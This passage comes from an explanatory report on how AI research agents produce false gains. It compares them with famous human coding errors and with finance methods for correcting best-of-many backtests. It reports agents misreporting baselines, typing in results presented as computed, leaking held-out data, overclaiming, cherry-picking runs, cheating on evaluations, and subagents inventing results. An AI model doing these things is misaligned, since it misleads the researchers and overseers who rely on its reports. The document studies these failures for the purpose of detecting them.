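- In 23, it had used held-out data during development, which is a form of leakage.
- In 21, it drew misleading comparisons or conclusions.
- In 15, it misreported the baseline's results.
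- In two, it had typed results into the code and presented them as computed.

Many of these failures did not involve a gain. About half of the projects explored a question, such as how much hardware noise an algorithm can tolerate, and had no single score to improve.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

A number that contradicts the evidence may still come from the agent's own files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 211 numerical results from 18 of the papers by hand and found 53 that lacked proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files as the result of a different experiment, measure or run. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, they estimated that about four in five unsupported numbers were mismatched in this way.

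Some of these errors could easily create a false gain. One paper reported the baseline's fidelity of 0.9992 as that of its proposed method. Others reported the result of a single seed as the average over several. One reported that a quantum circuit needed 1.57 times as many of a certain operation, but the only 1.57 in the files was a running time in seconds.

Mistakes like these could come from a script that reads the wrong line, from careless writing or from deliberate misreporting, and the files do not show which. If the cause is a script, the error is a parsing bug, and bugs of that kind can also misdirect a search. The six numbers with no source are just as hard to interpret, because an agent may have computed a figure correctly and never saved it.

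Lee and colleagues describe one clear bug in an agent's checking code. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but its launch script included only one setting. The agent then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, but took the list of runs from the launch script instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. The agent kept relying on this check in later reviews.

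They found related lapses in 58 of the 64 runs they read closely. In those runs, the agent accepted a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or called a result satisfactory despite evidence against it. Only some of these weak checks will have hidden an error.

### Overclaiming, selection and cheating

An agent can also run an experiment correctly and then claim too much for it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) analyses 800 runs, covering eight models on 100 research tasks each. It finds overclaiming in 78.1% of runs, a discrepancy in the implementation in 72.1%, and circular validation in 69.0%. Circular validation broadly means testing a result against something that already assumes it. It is the closest of the three to a scoring fault, but it can happen in code that has no bugs. The percentages overlap heavily because a single run can show all three problems.

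Lee and colleagues cite a similar figure from an older benchmark, MLR-Bench, which found fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of coding-agent tasks. Fabricated and invalidated results are very different problems, and we can't tell from the combined figure how common either is.

Selection luck has received less attention. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a case study, InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset and barely mentioned doing so. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluator removed the selection that the task's rules did not allow.

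When a model cheats outright, its headline result can depend almost entirely on how the evaluator scores the cheating. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The higher figure is beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

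### Agents that gave up their own false findings

Some agents do catch their mistakes. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model for each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's work. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

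The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. But Kirgis and colleagues read the model's logs and all the code it had committed, and found no sign that it had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. This surprised them, since seven of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had predicted that the agent would cherry-pick its results or try analyses until one looked significant.

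Instead, the agent dropped attractive claims when they failed further checks. In a study of the personas that language models adopt, it gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the fairer comparison overturned the paper's main claim. In the other study, on detecting when new data differ from a model's training data, an experiment with a second model seemed to reverse the agent's negative finding until the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

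The main agent also caught five cases in which subagents, the helpers it delegated work to, had invented or misrepresented results. None of these results reached the final papers. Kirgis and colleagues had told the main agent to double-check its helpers, so an agent without that instruction might have missed some of these cases.

The papers failed mostly because of poor research judgement. The agent abandoned its ideas too early and tested them on small or artificial datasets. After several detectors had failed, it argued that no detector of that type could work, which one reviewer called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". This is also overclaiming, but it exaggerates a failure instead of a gain. A repeat of this study with GPT-5.6 Sol also ended in an honestly reported negative finding.

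Two research questions are far too few to set against the 135 papers in *Into the Unknown*. *NatureBench* (2026), in which agents try to match the best results in papers from Nature and its sister journals, offers some support for the view that with outside scoring and some protection against leaks, an agent that fails will usually just get a low score. Most of the runs that fell short produced working code, but the method was too weak or the implementation too shallow. *NatureBench* also reports that its procedures caught the tasks prone to leakage or gaming, and that the extreme scores were legitimate.

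### What range the figures support

Dividing the main counts by cause shows how little they reveal about scoring bugs.

| Evidence | Faulty scoring or checking | Leakage | Report differs from the work | Overclaiming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA2 audit, 11 apparent records | No count, since the agent did not do the scoring | 2 clear cases, 3 doubtful | No count | No count |
| ResearchArena, 117 papers | No count | No count | About 44 papers | No count |
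| *Into the Unknown*, 135 papers | No separate count | 23 papers | 90 papers differ from their code | 21 papers |
| *KernelBench-Verified*, seven models | Baseline: 21.2% of problems; weak tests: 11.6% | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Shadow evaluations, two papers | One error in the statistics, which the agent found | No count | Five misreports by subagents, all caught | At least one paper |

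None of these studies separates ordinary bugs in agent-written scoring code from other causes of false gains. That would require rescoring a large sample of claimed gains with correct code, then working out why each score changed. *KernelBench-Verified* did the rescoring, but it corrected faults in a benchmark that people had written.

Of the 11 apparent records on research tasks in the AIRA2 audit, two (18%) were false, or five (45%) if the doubtful cases are counted as false. The range of 18% to 45% is too narrow because the sample is so small. If the 11 results were a random sample, finding five false ones would be consistent with a true rate of about 17% to 77%.

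The share of papers with some mismatch or integrity failure ranges from 5% to 77% across the agents in ResearchArena and from 27% to 100% across those in *Into the Unknown*. These ranges don't estimate how often agents report false gains, because many of the failing papers may have a sound main result and some of the passing ones may faithfully report a measured gain that is not real.

Newer models did better within *Into the Unknown*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the integrity check on 9 of 15 papers and GPT-6 Astra on 4, although GPT-6 Astra was also the judge. Claude Opus 5 failed on all 15 and Opus 5.5 on 11. Comparisons between studies are much less reliable. In ResearchArena, 31% of the papers by Claude Code running Opus 4.6 had mismatches, whereas the newer Opus 4.8 failed on every paper in *Into the Unknown*. *Into the Unknown* used stricter criteria and harder projects, which probably explain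 the difference better than any decline in honesty.

How often gains are false depends on the kind of solution as well as the task and the model. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examines 252 solutions, the best of three attempts by each model on each task in a set of AI research problems. Most combined established techniques, and only three still counted as novel after human review. Agents that departed from standard techniques had more often exploited a loophole in the evaluation than found a new method that worked. A high score from an unfamiliar method is therefore more likely to be false than the same score from a familiar one.

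## What do errors in human scientists' code show about how such bugs survive?

Research agents are too new for anyone to know how long their scoring bugs can last or what eventually exposes them. Human scientists have made similar mistakes for decades, and other researchers have traced some of them from the faulty code to the published claim. Five well-known errors lasted between three and fifteen years, and none made a program crash or print a warning.

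### A flipped sign and a readable map

In December 2006, the structural biologist Geoffrey Chang and his colleagues at the Scripps Research Institute retracted three papers in *Science*, and they later retracted two more in other journals. The papers gave the shapes of MsbA and EmrE, two bacterial transporter proteins of a kind that contributes to drug resistance. Gawrylewski reports in *Retractions unsettle structural bio* that other papers had cited the five 729 times.

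Crystallographers work out a protein's shape by firing X-rays at a crystal and measuring the spots that the scattered rays produce. The spots come in pairs, and heavy atoms added to the crystal make one member of a pair slightly stronger than the other. The method depends on that small difference:

Δ = |F(h, k, l)| − |F(−h, −k, −l)|

Here F(h, k, l) describes the wave behind one spot and F(−h, −k, −l) the wave behind its partner. Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, explains that a program written in Chang's laboratory swapped the two values while converting the data between formats. The swap reversed the sign of every difference between the paired values without changing its size.

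The next step failed to catch the mistake. The differences always fit two arrangements of the heavy atoms, one the mirror image of the other, so researchers calculate a map of the protein from each and keep the readable one. With correct data, only the true arrangement gives a readable map, but with the signs flipped, only its mirror image does. Chang's team therefore got a map that looked reasonable but showed the protein reversed, and tried to fit a normal protein into it.

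Jeffrey flipped the signs in two sound datasets from other proteins and found that the usual quality statistics barely changed, because they depend on the size of the differences. In a sharp map, an expert would notice helices twisting the wrong way, but the twist is very hard to see at 4.5 ångströms, the resolution of Chang's first map.

One warning sign was the free R factor, which measures how badly a model predicts spots that the researchers kept out of the fitting, much like a holdout score. For MsbA it was at the high end of the range for such blurry data. The team blamed disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the model at once, which lowered the free R factor by 7 percentage points. But the gap between the model's error on the fitted data and on the withheld data grew from 7 points to 11, a sign of overfitting. The team had also picked the withheld spots at random, although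 symmetry in the crystal linked them to the spots used for fitting. This leakage made the free R factor look better than it should have.

Some biochemists doubted the structures from the start. Christopher Higgins, who studied the same family of proteins, told Gawrylewski that his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". Petsko (2007), in *And the second shall be first*, reports that several scientists could not publish results that contradicted the structures, and that at least one had a grant application rejected for the same reason. In September 2006, Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher in Switzerland published a much sharper structure of a related protein that did not match Chang's. Chang blamed about ten lines of code in a program, saying "I didn't question it then".

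### Numbers that lost their labels

Three of the other errors are even simpler, since each one matched numbers to the wrong names or left some of them out.

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by 0.1% a year on average, while those with less debt had grown by about 3% to 4%. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited the work to support austerity. *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) found that the formula in the economists' spreadsheet averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which left out five of the 20 countries: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

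The breakdown by Herndon and colleagues shows that the row error accounts for only a small part of the mistake in the −0.1% figure. The row error still became famous, and the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013) attributes the figure to "a basic Excel error".

| Calculation | Average growth with debt above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| All data, every year counted equally | 2.2% |
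| Row error only | 1.9% |
| Some early years left out and every country counted equally, no row error | 0.3% |
| The same, with the row error | 0.0% |
| The same, with a copying error as well | −0.1% |

Most of the fall came from two deliberate choices. Reinhart and Rogoff left out several early post-war years for three countries, which reduced New Zealand's high-debt period to one year, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. They then gave each country equal weight, so that one year counted as much as Britain's 19 years of high debt. Herndon and colleagues consider this weighting arbitrary, though they accept that 19 consecutive years in one country may not deserve 19 times the weight of one year elsewhere. Fixing only the row and copying errors would have given growth of 0.3% and left the headline finding much the same.

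The spreadsheet error was discovered after Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, could not reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's result from the data they had made public. His professor, Robert Pollin, at first assumed that Herndon must be wrong because Reinhart and Rogoff were so eminent. Reinhart and Rogoff sent their working spreadsheet on 4 April 2013, and Herndon, Pollin and Michael Ash posted their critique 11 days later. Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged the error but defended their broader approach.

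The second case could have harmed patients. From 2006, researchers at Duke University published a way to predict which cancer drugs would help a patient. They compared cells that a drug killed with cells that resisted it, picked the genes whose activity differed most, and looked for the same pattern in tumours. Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, of the MD Anderson cancer centre in Texas, examined the method because colleagues there wanted to use it. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, describe what they found:

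- Several gene lists were off by one row, so they named the neighbours of the genes that the software had picked.
- For several drugs, the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" were the wrong way round. A predictor built on them would recommend a drug to the patients least likely to benefit.
- One test set of 122 samples contained only 84 different ones, and some samples appeared as sensitive in one column and resistant in another.

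A later study reported an AUC of 0.943 for its best-performing drug. AUC measures how well a predictor separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Baggerly and Coombes got 0.348 when they recalculated the AUC as closely as they could. The general method did no better than chance when they applied it without the errors.

They had to do this without the original analysis scripts. They identified the cells behind one unlabelled file by comparing its 8,958 rows with every row of a public database until all of them matched. They first published their doubts in 2007. The Duke team replied that its method was reproducible, and two corrections failed to remove the problems. One replacement list of 95 samples still had 15 duplicates, six of them with contradictory labels. In 2009 a clinical trial was still using the predictions to assign patients to treatments.

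The results had also seemed to make biological sense. The paper on the drug cisplatin pointed out that its list included genes for DNA repair, which help cells resist the drug. Baggerly and Coombes reproduced 41 of the 45 entries by shifting the list one row. The four they could not reproduce this way were the DNA-repair entries, two of which were not even on the type of chip that had supplied the data. In 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that the lead author of the 2006 paper had reported false data in this work, so honest mistakes do not explain the whole case.

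The third error affected a tool that many chemists shared. The Willoughby–Hoye scripts help them identify a molecule by predicting its NMR spectrum, a set of signals whose positions depend on the molecule's structure. A flexible molecule takes several shapes, so the scripts average the predicted signals and give more weight to shapes with lower energy:

δ = Σᵢ wᵢ δᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ/RT) ÷ Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ/RT)

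Here δᵢ is the signal's position for shape i, Eᵢ is the energy of that shape, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. The energies and signals came from separate files, which the scripts matched by their order in a list. But the Python function that lists files does not guarantee any order, and the order differs between operating systems.

Suppose a molecule spends 90% of its time in a shape with a signal at 120 parts per million and 10% in a shape with a signal at 124. The correct average is 120.4. If the script reads the files in the wrong order and swaps the weights, it outputs 123.6, and a chemist comparing this with a measured spectrum could reject the right molecule.

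A team studying compounds from a cyanobacterium discovered the fault. ChemistryViews, a chemistry news site, reports that the team ran the scripts on four operating systems and got wrong results on Ubuntu 16 and on one of two versions of macOS. The header of the corrected script, *nmr-data_compilation.py* (Willoughby, Luo and Sun, 2019), dates the original to August 2013 and the fix to August 2019. Nobody knows how many published structures the fault affected, partly because chemists seldom state which operating system they used.

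All three errors arose because the code or spreadsheet identified data by position. Baggerly and Coombes had seen this in an earlier dataset, where somebody had deleted one spreadsheet cell and moved the rest of the column up, which mislabelled about a third of the data. They now keep names attached to their data and avoid codes such as 0 and 1. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' example of a log-loss of zero is closely related, though there the agent supplied names to a function that expected numbers.

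### Brain activity in people with no task

The longest-lived of the five bugs came to light when researchers analysed data in which there was nothing to find. Functional MRI (fMRI) studies look for clusters of neighbouring points in the brain that become active during a task. Random noise also forms clusters, so researchers need to know how large a cluster must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A program called 3dClustSim, part of the free software package AFNI, estimated this by simulation:

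1. Fill a brain-sized volume with random noise.
2. Smooth the noise so that it resembles a real scan.
3. Rescale it to a standard strength.
4. Record the sizes of the clusters, and repeat many times.

The smoothing weakened the noise near the edges of the volume, so hardly any clusters formed there. In effect, the program searched a smaller brain than the real one, so it underestimated how often chance produces a large cluster.

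In *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015) ran a null test, which applies an entire analysis to data with no real effect. They were not looking for this bug. They took scans of 396 healthy people at rest, treated the scans as if the people had been performing tasks, and ran about 1.9 million group analyses with AFNI and its two main rivals, SPM and FSL. A sound method would find activity in 5% of the analyses. With a common way of defining clusters, the packages found it in up to 60%.

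AFNI's false-positive rates were often the highest. Eklund and colleagues read its code to find out why and discovered the bug, which was then 15 years old. AFNI's developers fixed it in May 2015, but the fix helped only a little. In one example from *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2017), it reduced the rate from 31.0% to 27.1%, or from 11.5% to 8.6% with a stricter definition of a cluster.

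The main problem was an assumption built into all three packages, that the similarity between two points in the brain falls off with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans, distant points were more alike than that. A programmer who checked every line of 3dClustSim against its design could have found and fixed the bug, but the program would still have raised false alarms at more than five times the intended rate. The press concentrated on the bug, as it had with the spreadsheet.

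Eklund and colleagues found excess false positives with every pretend task, including one whose timing was random. They considered whether some of these false positives might be real, since resting brains are not truly inactive. But if people's brains changed in a regular way during a scan, the excess should have appeared with some pretend tasks and mostly vanished with the randomly timed one. In *Cluster failure revisited* (2018), Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols responded to further criticisms of the pretend tasks and stood by the original findings.

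The consequences for published research were uneven. *Which Findings from the Functional Neuroimaging Literature Can We Trust?* (2016) estimates that about 3,500 studies used the looser definition of a cluster and more than 8,500 used the stricter one. Its assessment of the second group is considerably more optimistic.

### Leakage in one field after another

A bug in a shared program can mislead thousands of users, but teams can also make the same mistake independently. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects reviews that found leakage in scientific papers using machine learning. The reviews date from 2012 onwards and cover fields from toxicology to satellite imaging.

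| Field | Year of review | Papers examined | Papers with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 2018 | 58 | 11 (19%) |
| Satellite imaging | 2019 | 17 | 17 (100%) |
| Clinical epidemiology | 2019 | 71 | 48 (68%) |
| Neuropsychiatry | 2020 | 100 | 53 (53%) |
| Medicine | 2021 | 24 | 21 (88%) |

These percentages probably overstate how common leakage is across science, because people tend to review a field when they already suspect a problem. Many of the reviews also give the number of faulty papers without the total number examined. Still, peer review repeatedly let leakage through in fields that had little contact with one another.

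### Who found the errors, and how

| Error | How long it lasted | Why people believed the result | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped sign | 2001 to 2006 | Normal quality statistics, and no rival structure | A conflicting structure from another laboratory |
| Spreadsheet rows | 2010 to 2013 | Eminent authors and a timely conclusion | A student's failed replication, then the spreadsheet itself |
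| Shifted rows and reversed labels | 2006 to at least 2009 | High accuracy and a biological explanation | Re-analysis from raw data by outside statisticians |
| File order | 2013 to 2019 | Correct results on some computers | Users who tried other operating systems |
| Weak noise at the edges | About 2000 to 2015 | Ordinary-looking p-values | Outside researchers' test on data with no effect |

In all five cases the result was believable, at least to people who did not know the subject closely, and in most it was also welcome. Outsiders found the error every time, but this does not show that they find most bugs, because a team that catches its own error before publication usually leaves no public record of it, and even later corrections rarely become famous. In *Erratum*, for example, Bowring, Maumet and Nichols (2020) corrected their own comparison of fMRI packages after follow-up work revealed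 a problem.

The known cases are also biased towards important claims that somebody had a reason to check. They are weak evidence of how long a typical bug survives, because the list leaves out bugs that nobody has found. For the same reason, the methods that caught these five may not catch the rest.

The cases are better evidence about what a check needs in order to catch a bug. Chang's team could have kept recalculating its quality statistics without seeing the flipped sign, and a chemist with one computer could have kept rerunning the scripts and getting the same wrong answer. The outsiders found the errors because they had something the original analysis lacked, such as a second structure, another operating system or data with a known answer.

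Access to the code mattered too, but it was not enough. Herndon and his professors needed 11 days once they had the spreadsheet, whereas Baggerly and Coombes spent years on reconstruction. Eklund and colleagues say they could never have identified the AFNI bug if the software had not been open source. Yet anybody could have read that code during the previous 15 years, and the bug was found only after an odd result gave somebody a reason to look.

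### Speed, and who depends on the result

Research agents can build on an error faster than these scientists did. Chang's faulty program contributed to five papers in about four years, and the earlier structures influenced how the team read its later maps. At the pace of Karpathy's loop, about 100 experiments a night, an agent would run about 110,000 in the three years that the spreadsheet error lasted. Chang's rivals could also object after each paper, while an agent's loop has no such pauses unless somebody builds them in.

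Speed also has an advantage, because an agent's experiments are often quick to repeat. Many systems also save every version of the code along with its output. Kirgis and colleagues could read all the code that their agent had committed, which Baggerly and Coombes could not do in the Duke case. If somebody decides to re-analyze an agent's work, it might take days instead of the years that the Duke re-analysis took.

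The human errors were found because people outside the team needed the result or had evidence against it. Doctors wanted to use the Duke predictor, chemists were trying to identify a molecule, and Locher had a conflicting structure of his own. Outsiders also examine some agent results, such as Sakana AI's GPU kernels. But if experiment 212 of 700 in an agent's loop produces a false gain, nobody except the agent relies on that result.

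Bugs can also survive when other scientists use the results. For five years, scientists who relied on Chang's structures doubted the evidence that conflicted with them, and journals and a funding panel rejected some of that evidence. An agent makes a similar mistake when a false record leads it to discard a better candidate.

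## How does quantitative finance correct for choosing the best of many backtests?

Finance researchers have worked for decades on selection luck, the tendency of the best of many noisy scores to be too high. Their formulas use the number of strategies tried to estimate how high the best score would be by luck alone.

### Why finance met the problem early

A backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on past prices. The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, the strategy's mean return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A fund that beats safe government debt by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

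Backtests take so little computing that a researcher can run millions of them, but the stock market has only one history, and new data arrives only as time passes. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, add that researchers almost never report how many strategies they tried before finding the one they publish.

To show the effect, they generated about four years of daily prices as a random walk, so no strategy could have had any skill. They then tried 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule, varying the entry day, the holding period, the loss at which to exit, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best version had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test of that one rule, which ignored the other 8,799, put the chance that its true Sharpe ratio was below zero at less than 1%.

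Bailey and colleagues compare unreported trials to an old fraud. A swindler sends a market forecast to 10,240 people, telling half that prices will rise and half that they will fall. The next month he writes only to the people who received the correct forecast, and again splits them in half. After ten rounds, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row and have no way of knowing about the other 10,230.

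### White's reality check

The economist Alfred Cowles used simulations in 1933 to study whether investment advisers did better than chance. Researchers still had no simple, general way to test the best result from a large search when White (2000) returned to the problem in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*.

One existing option was the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below 5% across 100 strategies means testing each one at the 0.05% level. The correction is valid however the strategies are related, but it is much too strict if most of them are near-copies of each other.

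White's test starts from the assumption that even the best strategy is no better than a benchmark, such as buying the whole market and holding it. In outline, it works like this:

1. For every strategy and every day, subtract the benchmark's return from the strategy's return. Average the differences for each strategy, and record the highest average.
2. Build an artificial history by drawing blocks of consecutive days at random from the real one. Use the same days for every strategy.
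3. Work out each strategy's average in the artificial history and subtract its average in the real one. This removes any apparent skill and leaves only random variation. Record the highest result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the highest result is at least as large as the real one.

Because every strategy is tested on the same artificial days, near-copies rise and fall together, and a hundred of them barely raise the best score expected by luck above that of one. The researcher therefore doesn't have to decide how many of the trials were really different. However, the test needs the daily returns of every strategy, including the failures. White points out that correcting for other people's searches would require their data too.

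In an early application, Sullivan, Timmermann and White added many trading rules to the 26 from an earlier study and tested them all on 100 years of daily data for the Dow Jones index (*Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*).

### The best score that luck would produce

A simpler method needs only the number of trials and the spread of their scores. Suppose that N strategies have no skill and that their Sharpe ratios are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance V. The expected value of the highest one is approximately

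√V × K(N), where K(N) = (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

Here √V is the standard deviation of the scores, e is about 2.718, and γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577. Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below x. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, the value that 99% of draws fall below.

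K(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. The proof by Bailey and colleagues uses the fact that the maximum of many such draws roughly follows a curve called the Gumbel distribution. All N draws fall below x with probability Φ(x)ᴺ, and for large N

Φ(x)ᴺ ≈ exp(−exp(−(x − a)/b))

The constants a and b set the curve's position and width. We can find them by making the two sides agree at two points:

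- At x = a, the right side is exp(−1). The left side has about the same value if each draw has a 1/N chance of exceeding a, so a = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N).
- At x = a + b, the right side is exp(−1/e). The left side matches if each draw has a 1/(Ne) chance of exceeding a + b, so a + b = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)).

The mean of a Gumbel distribution is a + γb, or equivalently (1 − γ)a + γ(a + b). Substituting the two values gives K(N). For ten trials, this is 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79, or about 1.57. That is slightly above the exact expected maximum of ten draws, 1.54, but the gap shrinks as N grows.

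To apply this to backtests, we need to know how much a Sharpe ratio varies by chance. The annual Sharpe ratio is the per-period ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of periods in a year. If a strategy has no skill, its annual Sharpe ratio measured over y years has a standard deviation of about 1/√y. The best of N such strategies will therefore have a measured annual Sharpe ratio of about K(N)/√y.

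| Trials | K(N) | Best annual Sharpe ratio from luck, 1 year of data | The same, 5 years of data | Years of data needed to keep it down to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 14.9 |

Bailey and colleagues call the last column the minimum backtest length. They calculate that with five years of data, a researcher can try about 45 independent strategies before the best is expected to reach a Sharpe ratio of 1 by luck. In the table, going from 100 trials to 10,000 raises the best Sharpe ratio expected from luck by only about half.

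In the random-walk example, the expected best of 8,800 independent trials over four years would be about 1.9. The actual best was 1.27, probably because many of the rules overlapped, such as those that bought on the 11th business day and held for four or five days.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The luck threshold is an average, so a score slightly above it proves little. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) combines the threshold with a measure of the uncertainty in the winner's Sharpe ratio.

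That measure is the probabilistic Sharpe ratio (PSR), which compares a measured Sharpe ratio, SR, with a benchmark, SR*:

PSR(SR*) = Φ( (SR − SR*) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − skew × SR + ((kurt − 1) ÷ 4) × SR²) )

T is the number of returns in the backtest. The same lead over the benchmark counts for more in a longer backtest, because √(T − 1) is larger.

Skewness measures how lopsided the returns are. It is negative for a strategy that makes small gains on most days and occasionally loses heavily, as a seller of insurance does. A backtest can easily miss the rare losses, so negative skewness increases the denominator and lowers the PSR. Kurtosis measures how often extreme returns occur. It is 3 for a normal distribution, and higher values also lower the PSR.

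The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) is the PSR with the luck threshold as the benchmark:

DSR = PSR(√V × K(N))

Researchers usually require a DSR of at least 0.95. If somebody tested only one strategy, there was no selection, so the benchmark is zero and the DSR equals the ordinary PSR. (The formula for K(N) works only for two or more trials.)

Every Sharpe ratio in the PSR formula, including those used to calculate V, has to be per period. For daily data, this means dividing annualized ratios by √252, or about 15.9, since a year has about 252 trading days.

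### One agent's search, worked through

*What survives honest evaluation?* (Gençay, 2026) applied these corrections to a language-model agent that searched for trading strategies. The agent, running GPT-4.1, built 100 strategies, 99 of them valid, for trading 453 large US stocks. It tested them only on data from 2017 to 2021, and the system hid data from 2022 to 2025 from the search. The simulation charged realistic trading costs. The system recorded every strategy it scored in a trial ledger, which came to 102 trials including a few reference strategies.

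The best strategy traded against recent price moves, using a momentum indicator and trading volume. Its annual Sharpe ratio was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for buying and holding all the stocks.

The DSR calculation runs as follows:

1. K(102) is about 2.54. Gençay's luck threshold was 1.21, so the trials' Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.48.
2. Dividing by √252 turns 1.69 and 1.21 into daily values of about 0.106 and 0.076.
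3. Five years contain about 1,259 trading days. The gap of 0.030 multiplied by √1,258 is about 1.07.
4. The denominator is very close to 1 if the returns are roughly normal.
5. Φ(1.07) is 0.86, which is below the required 0.95.

With daily returns, the last two terms of the denominator have little effect. Even a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10 would lower the DSR only from 0.86 to 0.84.

The number of trials matters far more. The same strategy would have scored above 0.999 if somebody had proposed it in advance and tested nothing else. Buying and holding all the stocks scores 0.99 as a single planned test, but only 0.45 when Gençay deflates it as though it were the best of the 102 trials.

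The strategy would also have passed if the code had mistakenly used annualised Sharpe ratios while counting the returns in days. The number inside Φ would have been about 11 instead of 1.07, which would have made the DSR almost 1.

Over the four hidden years, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.18 and earned 4.7%, while buying and holding earned 40.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the Sharpe ratio runs from −0.80 to 1.14, which is consistent with a bad strategy or a moderately good one, but not with the 1.69 the agent found.

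The 0.86 means that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.21 would score below 1.69 in about 86% of five-year samples, not that there is a 14% chance the result was luck. This standard is demanding, since 1.69 failed it even though the best of 102 independent strategies with no skill and the same spread of scores would reach 1.69 in only about 2% of searches. The failed DSR is therefore weaker evidence against the strategy than its result on the hidden years.

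The verdict also depends on what counts as a trial. The formula assumes that the trials are independent (*Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, 2018), but the agent's 99 valid strategies used only 22 different combinations of inputs. In a follow-up with the same system, *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), Gençay found that about 100 trials contained only six to eight effectively independent streams of returns. Using an effective number of trials would have lowered the threshold in those searches by 0.19 to 0.36. The same reduction here would raise the DSR to between 0.93 and 0.97, a range that includes the pass mark.

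Gençay uses the full count because it is more cautious. The follow-up also tried applying the threshold while the search was running, which gave the agent a way to influence the threshold.

Neither the threshold nor the DSR protects against leakage. When Gençay deliberately gave a strategy the next day's returns, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of about 35 and a DSR of 1.00.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

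A second correction tests the selection process instead of the winning strategy. If the process is useful, the strategy that does best on one set of data should also beat most of the others on different data. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the estimated chance that this strategy will fall below the median on the different data.

A researcher could check the winning strategy by holding back the last few years of data. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) argues that this check is unreliable. Researchers already know how markets behaved in those years and may design their strategies accordingly. Short histories leave too little data for both design and testing, and a different choice of years could reverse the result. The method also ignores how many strategies the researcher tried. This last objection is weaker if a system really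 does hide the held-back data and tests only one winner on them.

Their alternative uses all the data for both purposes by swapping blocks:

1. Make a table with one row per day and one column per strategy, containing the returns.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, usually 16, and keep the days in order within each block.
3. Choose eight blocks for selection and use the other eight for testing. There are 12,870 ways to do this.
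4. For each split, find the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio on the selection half.
5. Find that strategy's rank on the testing half, counting from the worst, and divide it by the number of strategies plus one. Call the result ω. A value of 0.5 is the median.
6. Calculate λ = ln(ω ÷ (1 − ω)), which is negative when the strategy ranks below the median.
7. The PBO is the share of splits in which λ is zero or less.

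Four blocks, A to D, give six splits. A researcher would select on A and B and test on C and D, then do the reverse, and repeat this for the other two pairings.

On the random-walk prices, where the best of the 8,800 rules had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, the PBO was 55%, so choosing the winner was no better than choosing at random. Bailey and colleagues then added a real monthly pattern to another random series. The best rule had a similar Sharpe ratio, 1.54, but the PBO was only 13%. They also tested the method on artificial data where they could calculate the right answer another way. The average error was about 2 percentage points and the largest about 10, and the errors were nearly always on the cautious side.

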